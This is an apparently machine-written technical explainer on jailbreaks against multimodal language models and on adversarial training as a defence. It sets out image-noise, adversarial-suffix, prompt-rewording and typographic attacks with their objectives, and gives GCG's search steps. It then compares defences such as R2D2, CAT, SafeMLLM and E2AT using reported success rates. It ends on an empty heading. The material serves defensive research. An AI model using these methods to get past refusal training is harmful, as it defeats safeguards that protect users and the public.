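# Adversarial training against jailbreaks in multimodal language models: defending image and text inputs together

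## How multimodal models are attacked, and what adversarial training is

A multimodal model is a large language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is an input designed to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. An attacker can use text, images, or both together to jailbreak a multimodal model, but only text to jailbreak a text-only model.

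Adversarial training is a defence that generates attacks against the model as it trains and teaches it to withstand them. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and have only recently applied it to multimodal models. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe their work in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* as the first attempt to do so.

### From a picture to an answer

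*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple version of a design that many open multimodal models share. Suppose a user gives the later version, LLaVA-1.5, a photograph of people loading a car and asks how many suitcases they have. The model works with images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its *vision encoder* is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides the photograph into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and outputs one feature vector for each, 576 in all (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

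The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It normally takes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, as input and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's *embedding*. A small network, the *projector*, therefore maps each image vector into the space of token embeddings. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, 1,024 numbers per patch become 5,120. The first LLaVA did this mapping with a single matrix. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. The language model then processes the 576 projected vectors and the dozen or so embeddings of the question as one sequence.

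It writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a complete answer $a$ is a product over its $L$ tokens:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid x, q, a_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $q$ the question, $\theta$ the model's weights and $a_{<i}$ the part of the answer already written. Most attacks and defences in this field work by raising or lowering this number for some chosen $a$.

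LLaVA was trained in two stages, first the projector alone, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and then the projector and language model together, on conversations about pictures. The vision encoder, CLIP, stayed frozen throughout, so LLaVA inherits any weakness in CLIP. *Script* (2025) describes a successor to InternVL2.5 that still uses the same layout, with a small network connecting the vision encoder to the language model. Higher-resolution relatives of LLaVA cut the picture into tiles and pass as many as 2,880 vectors to the language model.

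Every step of this pipeline, from pixel to answer, is differentiable, which helps an attacker a great deal. Anyone with the weights can compute how slightly brightening a given pixel would change the probability of any chosen answer.

### Refusal, and what the attacker can see

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add safety training. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) names the two usual techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with the desired replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes it towards replies that a second model, built to mimic human preferences, scores highly. After this training, the model is very likely to open its reply to a harmful request with words such as "I'm sorry". A compliant opening is improbable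 but still possible, and jailbreaks exploit that possibility. In some open multimodal models, the safety training also took place before image input was added. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, for example, attach a vision encoder to Vicuna, a text model whose weights stay frozen.

Attacks differ in how much access they assume the attacker has. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds a *grey-box* case, where the attacker knows one component, such as an open vision encoder inside a closed product. Of the 65 works it tabulates, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box access, and 58 involve images or video. White-box attacks are the natural test for a defence because they come closest to the worst an attacker could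 do. They can also work on closed models by *transfer*, when an attacker optimises an input on an open model and then tries it on a closed one.

### Attacks through the image

The *perturbation set* is the set of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make to the input. For images, it is often every change that shifts no colour value in any pixel by more than some $\varepsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255 allows each one to change by up to 16 levels.

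*Image-noise attacks* optimise pixel values directly. For the attack called ImgJP, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, paired each harmful request $q_i$ with a target $a_i$ that merely begins to comply ("Sure, here is…"). They then searched for one picture that makes all these openings as probable as possible:

$$\max_{x} \sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q_i, x), \qquad x \in [0,255]^d$$

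The perturbation set here is every possible picture. Niu and colleagues started the search from a plain grey image and used 25 requests. The resulting picture worked on 92% of 100 further requests, both on MiniGPT-v2 and on MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA 2 as its language model. They also tried a harder version, in which a single bounded change had to work when added to any photograph from a category such as firearms or drugs. Its success rate on unseen requests and photographs ranged from 0 to 38%, depending on the category. Much of the attack's strength evidently came from the freedom to use any picture.

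Qi and colleagues' attack, which later papers call VAA (visual adversarial attack), leaves the harmful requests out of the optimisation altogether. They took 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and optimised a picture to make those sentences probable:

$$\min_{x \in B} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The set $B$ was either all pictures or those within 16, 32 or 64 levels of a photograph of a panda. The attackers then put the finished picture in front of ordinary harmful instructions. For instructions that asked for attacks on identity groups, MiniGPT-4 produced harmful output in 26.2% of samples with the unmodified panda and 78.5% with the unconstrained picture. For violence and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover, the rate rose from 50.1% to 84.0%, so the model already complied with half of these requests without an attack. Qi and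 colleagues compare the effect to tuning a prompt, because the picture moves the model into a generally harmful mode.

### Attacks through the text

The best-known text attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request as it is and append an *adversarial suffix*, a string of tokens chosen to minimise

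$$-\log p_\theta(\text{affirmative opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

They target only the opening of the model's reply because a harmful request has many possible answers, so no single text is the right target, and because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The opening must also repeat the request. Otherwise the search could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless, to which the model would reply "Sure".

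Each round of GCG has the following steps:

1. For every position in the suffix, use the gradient to list the $k$ replacement tokens that look most likely to lower the loss.
2. Draw a random batch of single-token replacements from these lists.
3. Run the model on every candidate to get its true loss.
4. Keep the best one and start again.

On Vicuna this drew out 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is will catch them. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by searching only readable prose. It starts with a human-written jailbreak prompt and has a language model reword it in various ways. Each version's fitness score is again the log-probability of an affirmative opening to the target model's reply. The highest-scoring prompts pass unchanged into the next generation, while the others exchange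 sentences and are reworded again. Words from high-scoring prompts also replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The search ends when the target model's reply contains no refusal phrase or the rounds run out. AutoDAN needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

### Why pixels are easier to search than tokens

A pixel can change by a small amount, and for small changes the gradient predicts the effect on the loss quite well. Tokens are discrete, so changing one means replacing it with another that is some distance away in embedding space. The gradient predicts the effect of that replacement poorly, so GCG uses it only to shortlist candidates, then tests them by running the model.

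Qi and colleagues compared the sizes of the image and text input spaces. In MiniGPT-4, an image takes up 32 positions in the sequence and has about $10^{362507}$ possible pixel settings, while 32 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 10,000 have $10^{128}$ possible combinations. Their text attack on the same 66 sentences took about 12 times the computation of the image attack and still reached a worse loss than even the tightly bounded image. The gap is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because the text attack used AutoPrompt, an older search method. In Zou and colleagues' tests, AutoPrompt produced the exact target string 25% of the time, against 88% for GCG. Qi and colleagues also warned that better discrete search might narrow the difference.

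Image and text attacks can have similar effects inside the language model. Niu and colleagues took the vectors that a successful jailbreak picture fed into LLaMA 2 and looked up the tokens with the closest embeddings. The string of nearest tokens worked on 30% of unseen requests. Random strings drawn from nearby tokens worked on 93%, with up to 20 tries per request. Text found this way could therefore do much of what the picture did.

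### Readable content, and attacks on both inputs

A *typographic attack* puts the harmful request into an image as readable text and pairs it with a harmless-looking prompt. It needs no optimisation or access to the model's weights. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes two that recur in this literature. FigStep renders the request as text on a blank image. MM-SafetyBench uses an image generator to draw something relevant to the request and adds the key words as text. The perturbation set here contains any image that a person could read, however far it is from an original picture, and the attack works only if the model reads the image correctly.

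Other attacks optimise picture and text together. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, define the general problem with separate limits, $\varepsilon_x$ on the image change $\delta_x$ and $\varepsilon_t$ on the text change $\delta_t$. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, search for one picture and one suffix that work across many requests, improving each with the other present. They optimise the two jointly because a picture and a suffix made separately and then combined often failed on other models. In their preliminary tests, a picture and a suffix used together transferred from MiniGPT-v2 to MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA more often than either did alone. Adding the picture also allows a shorter suffix, which is harder to detect.

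### Counting successes

The usual measure of all this is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge marks as having produced a harmful answer. For a set $D$ of harmful inputs,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,q)\in D} \mathbb{1}[\text{the judge marks the answer to } (x,q) \text{ as harmful}]$$

The result depends a good deal on how an attack is judged to have succeeded. Zou and colleagues checked answers for stock phrases, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists. An attack counts as a success if the answer contains none of "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and about two dozen others. This rule counts nonsense as a success and a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" as a failure.

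Judges that read the whole answer also disagree with each other. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4 and a purpose-built classifier. Averaged over six models, FigStep scored 51.7% with one judge and 25.1% with the other, while ImgJP scored 46.1% and 42.1%, so which attack looks stronger depends on the judge. Harmful requests paired with a blank image scored 44.5% and 39.9%, almost as high as ImgJP. An ASR therefore means little without the rate for no attack as a comparison. Weng and colleagues list ImgJP as an attack prepared on surrogate models, so these results don't show how well its white-box form works.

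What counts as harmful also varies. Niu and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 59% when they transferred their pictures to MiniGPT-v2. Of those 59 points, 25 were direct harmful answers, 15 were partly descriptions of the picture, and 19 only repeated or rephrased the request. Finally, models sample their answers at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. This means an ASR from one attempt per request isn't comparable to an ASR from twenty. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* for giving each input a probability of success rather than a yes or no.

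### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $(x, y)$ is an image with its correct label, $L$ is the loss, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The *inner problem* is the maximisation, which finds the perturbation in $S$ that most increases the loss while the model is fixed. The *outer problem* is the minimisation, which updates the weights to reduce the loss while the perturbation is fixed. Training alternates between the two because each update slightly changes the model's weak points.

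For the inner problem they used *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The sign of the gradient tells the attacker whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and $\alpha$ sets by how much. The projection $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge. (The name speaks of descent because the attacker descends on the negative of the loss.)

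A two-pixel image shows how this works. Suppose the pixels are $x = (0.6, 0.2)$, the weights are $w = (2, -1)$, and the model refuses with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Refusing is the correct behaviour, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(w \cdot x)$. Each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and $\alpha = 0.2$.

- **Start.** The score $w \cdot x$ is 1.0, the model refuses with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.
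- **First attack step.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is $(-0.54, 0.27)$, with signs $(-1, +1)$. The picture becomes $(0.4, 0.4)$, the probability of refusal falls to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.51.
- **Second attack step.** The same signs would give $(0.2, 0.6)$, but each pixel would then be 0.4 from where it began. The projection brings the picture back to $(0.3, 0.5)$. The probability of refusal is now 0.52 and the loss 0.64.
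- **Training step.** With the picture held at $(0.3, 0.5)$, one gradient step on the weights at learning rate 1 gives $w = (2.14, -0.76)$. On the attacked picture the probability of refusal goes back up to 0.57 and the loss down to 0.57.

In this toy model, $(0.3, 0.5)$ is the worst allowed picture, but in a deep network there may be a worse input than the one PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Any assurance from these results extends only to attacks inside $S$.

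### From labels to refusals

In classification the correct answer is one label from a short list, and an attack has succeeded when a different label wins. A language model can write anything. Yin and colleagues give this as the reason that most existing adversarial training does not carry over directly. The adaptation puts sentences where the labels were. Let $c$ be an opening that complies with a harmful request $q$, and $r$ a refusal. In outline, the attacker solves

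$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \log p_\theta(c \mid x+\delta,\, q)$$

and the defender then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta^*,\, q) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y' \mid x', q')$$

where $(x', q', y')$ is a harmless picture and question with a good answer.

The attack and the defense no longer share one loss. The change that makes compliance most probable may not be the one that makes refusal least probable, so a small worst-case loss in the min-max formula no longer strictly rules out every allowed attack. Having the attacker lower the probability of refusal directly would fix this mismatch, but Yin and colleagues caution that this can be too strong and leave the model producing meaningless text.

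The last term is needed because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. The two-pixel model shows how training can drift in that direction. Its update added 0.14 to one weight and 0.24 to the other, and since brightness is never negative, the refusal score rose for every possible picture, including unattacked ones. Training on harmless requests with proper answers counteracts this drift.

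In 2023 Qi and colleagues thought adversarial training was unpromising for multimodal language models. They wrote that it required too much computation at the scale of language models and that existing methods were designed for classification into discrete classes. They also noted that a jailbreak image need not look innocent, so a defence built for small, invisible changes can miss attacks that alter the image visibly. Zou and colleagues added that such defences had rarely been used in practice in computer vision because they were slow, lowered performance on ordinary inputs and covered only narrow kinds of attack.

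Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. VAA took 5,000 steps to make one image, so repeating that for each of 1,000 training updates would take five million steps. The attacks used in training therefore have to take far fewer steps or far less compute than the ones an attacker can run.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of weights trained in the outer problem. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has about 26 million entries. With an inner dimension of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 164,000, roughly 0.6% as many. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) used LoRA to teach LLaVA-1.5 to compare pictures, a task unrelated to safety. Yin and colleagues use it for adversarial training, applying it to the projector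 and the language model and leaving the vision encoder unchanged. A disturbed picture therefore still produces disturbed features, and the rest of the model has to refuse despite them.

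## Why training on one input leaves the other open

The argument for defending both inputs together has three premises:

1. Image and text reach the language model as one sequence of vectors. A jailbreak picture and a jailbreak suffix therefore act on the same weights, and either can make a compliant answer more probable.
2. The attacker chooses the input. Someone whose pictures fail can switch to text.
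3. Training against one perturbation set gives little protection against another.

If all of this holds, a defence is only as good as its result against the best attack available, since it can do well on average over a list of attacks and still fail badly against one of them.

The first two premises follow from how the models are built and used. The third is an empirical claim with good support from work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against small noise on every pixel. Its accuracy was 71.0% against that noise, but only 8.7% when the attacker could also choose to rotate and shift the picture.

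They distinguish two ways of scoring a model against perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$. With $\ell = 1$ when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails,

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S_i} \ell(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad R_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n} \ell(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A model that resists every adversarial image but no adversarial suffix has an $R_{\text{avg}}$ of 50% and an $R_{\max}$ of 100%. Tramèr and Boneh consider $R_{\max}$ the more natural measure for security. They also warn that combining separate defences may not protect against both kinds of attack, since an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

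### Training a language model on text attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models and defences and found no defence that was effective throughout. They also introduced R2D2, which trains a text-only model against GCG suffixes optimised on the model as it changes. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write its objective in a form equivalent to

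$$\min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta(r \mid q+\delta^*) \;+\; \log p_\theta(c \mid q+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y' \mid q')$$

The symbols are as before, except that the attack $\delta^*$ now changes the text. The second term is new and penalises the model for complying under attack. Mazeika and colleagues found they needed the last term to keep the model from refusing everything.

R2D2's perturbations are suffixes, as in GCG. Finding a suffix takes about 2,570 passes through the model for each example, so R2D2 is slow even though it renews its suffixes only every few training steps.

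CAT (continuous adversarial training), which Xhonneux and colleagues propose, keeps the loss and changes the set. It adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, with

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

and $\varepsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The shifted embeddings generally correspond to no words, so no user could type them, but gradient steps can search them quickly. Ten steps are enough, at 20 passes per example. One update of the weights took 3.2 seconds, against 1,568 for R2D2. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this saving as the reason that more recent work has turned to continuous attacks.

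CAT relies on resistance to these untypeable inputs carrying over to real text, and it largely did. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request to get past the model's defenses. In a test of 40 requests on Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, although the p-value they report (0.0075) fits a comparison of only about four models.

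The carry-over was limited even within text. PAIR still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". The training requests were mostly phrased as commands, and a polite rewording differed enough from them to get an answer.

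### The same language models with a vision encoder attached

Yin and colleagues tested whether text-side training protects a multimodal model. They trained the language model with R2D2 or CAT, using no images, then reconnected it to its vision encoder and projector. They ran six attacks on six models built this way. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Input attacked | Test requests | Six-model mean: undefended | R2D2 | CAT | LLaVA-7B: undefended | R2D2 | CAT |
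|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | image noise | 100, AdvBench | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 75.0 | 61.0 | 9.0 |
| VAA | image noise | 40, Harmful Instructions | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| GCG | text | 100, AdvBench | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 62.0 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| AutoDAN | text | 100, AdvBench | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| FigStep | readable image | 50, SafeBench-Tiny | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
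| MM-SafetyBench | readable image | 162, its own set | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 8.0 |

Text-side training gives some protection against image attacks, but a real gap remains. ImgJP still succeeds 32% of the time against R2D2 and 19.8% against CAT. R2D2 removes about half of ImgJP's successes and CAT about two thirds, almost exactly the reductions they achieve against AutoDAN, a text attack. Resistance to suffixes or shifted embeddings therefore carried over to image noise roughly as well as to a different kind of text. This fits Niu and colleagues' finding that strings of ordinary tokens can do much of what a jailbreak image does.

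R2D2 protects least against images that contain the request as readable text. It reduces FigStep's successes by only about a quarter, and on LLaVA-7B it doesn't reduce them at all. These images contain nothing like the optimised suffixes used in R2D2 training.

Yin and colleagues argue that training on discrete text leaves a model too weak against continuous image noise. CAT's lower averages are consistent with this, but on the two MiniGPT-4 models, ImgJP succeeded more often against CAT (23% and 50%) than against R2D2 (10% and 33%).

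On LLaVA-7B, the mean attack success rate is well below the worst case for both defences. CAT's mean over the six attacks is about 10%, and testing only GCG would give 3%, but AutoDAN reaches 27%. R2D2's mean is about 32%, and its GCG figure is also 32%, but ImgJP reaches 61%. An attacker would therefore do best with a text prompt against CAT and an image against R2D2.

Even the highest number in a column can understate $R_{\max}$, because an attacker can try several attacks on each request. Suppose ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN all ran on the same 100 AdvBench requests. Against CAT, an attacker who tried all three would succeed on at least 27 requests, and on 9 + 3 + 27 = 39 if no two attacks succeeded on the same request.

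The rates for the other attacks were measured on different requests, which may account for part of the difference between, say, FigStep and GCG. GCG was also limited to a single suffix for all requests, while AutoDAN generated a separate prompt for each, which probably explains some of the gap between their rates of 3% and 27%.

### A hardened encoder and a tuned prompt

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse case in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. One of the defences they tested hardens only the image side, replacing LLaVA's vision encoder with one retrained so that noise hardly changes its output. They evaluated it on JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark that combines text jailbreaks with readable images. The unweighted mean attack success rate across five attack types was 0.438 with the hardened encoder and 0.452 without it.

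The rates for the three text attacks barely changed, going from 0.64, 0.25 and 0.69 to 0.68, 0.28 and 0.64, because text never passes through the vision encoder. The rates for the two image attacks fell slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34 for FigStep and from 0.32 to 0.25 for the other. The encoder was trained on image noise, which none of the five attacks uses, so this experiment measures only how far the protection extends to other attacks. On a second model, mPLUG-Owl2, hardening lowered the FigStep rate from 0.32 to 0.04, but the rates for the text attacks again barely changed.

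Lu and colleagues also tested PAT (prompt adversarial tuning), a defence that places an optimised text prefix before the user's request and does not change the model's weights. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) reports that a prefix tuned against GCG attacks kept the average success rate of five text attacks to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B, a text-only model. In Lu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is a later Vicuna, the image attack FigStep succeeded at a rate of 0.37 with PAT and 0.36 without it. PAT helped against two of the three text attacks, but the one that wraps the request in a jailbreak template still succeeded at a rate of 0.64.

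### Leaving one input out of training

These comparisons set unlike methods against each other. An ablation is a cleaner test, because it keeps the method and drops one part of it. Lu and colleagues' own method, E2AT (also called ProEAT), trains on noisy images and GCG suffixes together. They trained the small multimodal model Bunny for one epoch with different numbers of attack steps on each input:

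| Bunny | Three text attacks | FigStep | Other readable-image attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.23, 0.07, 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Suffixes only (10 steps) | 0.40, 0.23, 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Image noise only (10 steps) | 0.00, 0.15, 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Both (20 image, 10 suffix) | 0.00, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Both (10 image, 50 suffix) | 0.00, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

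After suffix-only training, two of the three text attacks succeeded more often than on the undefended model, while the success rate of FigStep, an image attack, fell by two thirds. This is almost the opposite of what the simple version of the argument implies, which is that suffix training should protect text and leave images open. Image-only training reduced the mean attack success rate as much as one of the joint settings did.

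Part of the explanation may be which weights the training changes. Hardening the image encoder cannot affect how the model handles text, but E2AT updates the projector and the language model, whichever input it attacks. The image-only run still pairs noisy pictures with written harmful requests and trains the language model to refuse them, which can teach refusal in general. This doesn't explain why the suffix-only run did so badly, though, since that run also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Lu and colleagues report one result per setting, so an unlucky run is possible. They also give the number of suffix steps in the best joint run as 10 in their text and 50 in their results table.

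The ablation shows how each kind of training carries over to other attacks, but not whether image-only training withstands a determined GCG attacker. JailBreakV-28K's prompts are fixed in advance, and the reported results for the one-input models include no noise or suffixes newly optimised against those models.

Yin and colleagues' ablation has the complementary gap. Their method, SafeMLLM, optimises adversarial vectors placed before the request, where the image would be, and after it, where a suffix would be. They removed one group at a time and attacked the three 13B models with ImgJP:

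| Adversarial vectors in training | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 85% | 59% |
| Rear only | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Front only | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Front and rear | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the front vectors weakens the defense more than removing the rear ones, most clearly on InstructBLIP. This is expected, since the test attack comes through the image. Training on the rear vectors alone still blocked most of the ImgJP attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and nearly all of them on LLaVA. Yin and colleagues ran no text attack in this ablation, so it can't show how much the rear vectors help against suffixes, which they are presumably meant to counter.

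Together, the two ablations weaken the third premise. Training on one input can protect the other quite well when it updates the language model that both share. The amount of protection seems to depend on the model and the attack, so a defender cannot rely on it.

### Could one continuous attack cover both inputs?

The first premise can be turned against the case for attacking both inputs during training. If picture and text end up as vectors in the same sequence, a trainer could attack that sequence directly and forget about where the vectors came from. The logic is sound for a large enough perturbation set. When a set $T$ contains everything in $S$,

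$$\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(x+\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in T} \ell(x+\delta)$$

so a model that withstands all of $T$ also withstands all of $S$. A $T$ that held every sequence a picture or a suffix could produce would cover both.

In practice, trainers use much smaller sets. CAT shifts the embeddings of the request's tokens and adds no new ones, whereas a picture in LLaVA-1.5 adds 576 vectors before the request. SafeMLLM adds only eight vectors on each side of the request. Neither set contains all pictures, so the inequality gives no guarantee, and any protection against inputs outside the set must come from generalisation.

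That generalisation can be good. Yin and colleagues compared training on their eight front vectors with training on a real picture whose pixels they optimised in each round. ImgJP succeeded against LLaVA-7B 6% of the time after training with the vectors and 5% after training with the picture, and it never succeeded against LLaVA-13B after either. Using the picture made each training iteration four to seven times slower. They also tried perturbing the vectors inside several layers of the language model, which extends a text-only method called latent adversarial training. This was also slower than SafeMLLM, and ImgJP still succeeded 10% of the time on LLaVA-7B and 3% on LLaVA-13B. So training on a larger continuous attack doesn't necessarily give a better defence.

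Text-only results for latent adversarial training are mixed too. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it answers. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but the adversarially trained model was markedly less useful.

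Images containing readable text are the hardest case for the objection. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA on image noise plus a continuous attack on text embeddings, FigStep succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 7% when they used GCG suffixes for the text instead. The order reversed on the benchmark's other readable-image attack, which succeeded 0% of the time against the model trained with embedding attacks and 27% against the one trained with suffixes.

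Chance may explain much of these differences. Lu and colleagues' main results show 0.18 and 0.00 on the same two attacks for what appears to be the same combination of image noise and suffixes. SafeMLLM reduced FigStep's success rate to zero on all six models using only continuous vectors. The evidence therefore supports the objection fairly well for image noise, but is conflicting for readable images.

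### The theory of several perturbation sets

Tramèr and Boneh describe two simple ways to train against several sets. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each example and trains on whichever gives the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Both multiply the computation needed for the inner problem by the number of attacks.

They also proved that robustness to one set can rule out robustness to another. Their example is a classification task with two kinds of evidence. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature usually equals $y$, and 100 weak features have an average of $0.2y$ with a standard deviation of 1. Now take an input with $y = +1$:

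- **A small change everywhere.** The attacker lowers every feature by 0.4. The strong feature falls from 1 to 0.6 and keeps its sign. The weak features, whose sum averaged 20, now average $-20$ in total. A classifier that relies on them fails.
- **A large change in one place.** The attacker lowers the strong feature by 2, from 1 to $-1$. A classifier that relies on it fails. The same change applied to the weak features would only lower their expected sum from 20 to 18.

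Each classifier resists one attack because it relies on the evidence that the other attack destroys. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error from always guessing the same class. They call such pairs of attacks *mutually exclusive perturbations*.

The trade-off was smaller on real data, but it remained. Separate CIFAR-10 networks, each trained against one kind of change, kept 71.0% accuracy against small noise on every pixel and 66.2% against concentrated changes to fewer pixels. Without any trade-off, a single network could have kept up to 66.2% when the attacker chose between the two. The "max" strategy reached 61.1%. Across the experiments, training for robustness to several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training on each kind separately.

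Some of that price comes from the training procedure. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that both simple strategies often produced networks that were strong against one attack and weak against another. In their alternative, a single attack considers every set $p$ at every step:

$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_p}\big(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} \ell\big(x + \delta_p^{t+1}\big)$$

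Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $v_p$ is the step allowed by set $p$ that raises the loss fastest. At each iteration, the attack computes one candidate for each set and keeps the one with the highest loss, so it can switch between kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, training on this attack gave 47.0% accuracy against the union of three sets, compared with 40.6% for the best simple strategy.

In a union, the attacker still makes only one kind of change at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker mix two kinds, with a smaller allowance for each. Mixing pixel noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.7% to 56.0%. An attacker on a multimodal model has more freedom, because picture and text have separate limits and the attacker can use both in full. The attacker searches all pairs $(\delta_x, \delta_t)$ in $S_x \times S_t$, which include every attack on one input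 alone. Training that alternates between noisy pictures and suffixes never includes pairs in which both inputs are changed. This is a reason to attack both inputs within the same training example, although Wang and colleagues observe that most existing defences address one input at a time.

It is uncertain how much the predicted trade-off applies to jailbreaks. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, each attack destroys the evidence that protects against the other. Image noise and suffixes both leave the written request intact, so a model could in principle resist both by reading the request and refusing it. A trade-off seems more likely with a typographic attack, which moves the request from the text into the image, where the model has to read it despite any noise.

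Measuring how much protection is lost by training on only one input would require three models, one trained on image attacks, one on text attacks and one on both, each tested against new attacks of both kinds. Lu and colleagues' Bunny runs come closest, but they used fixed test prompts instead of new attacks.

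## Training against attacks placed among the token embeddings

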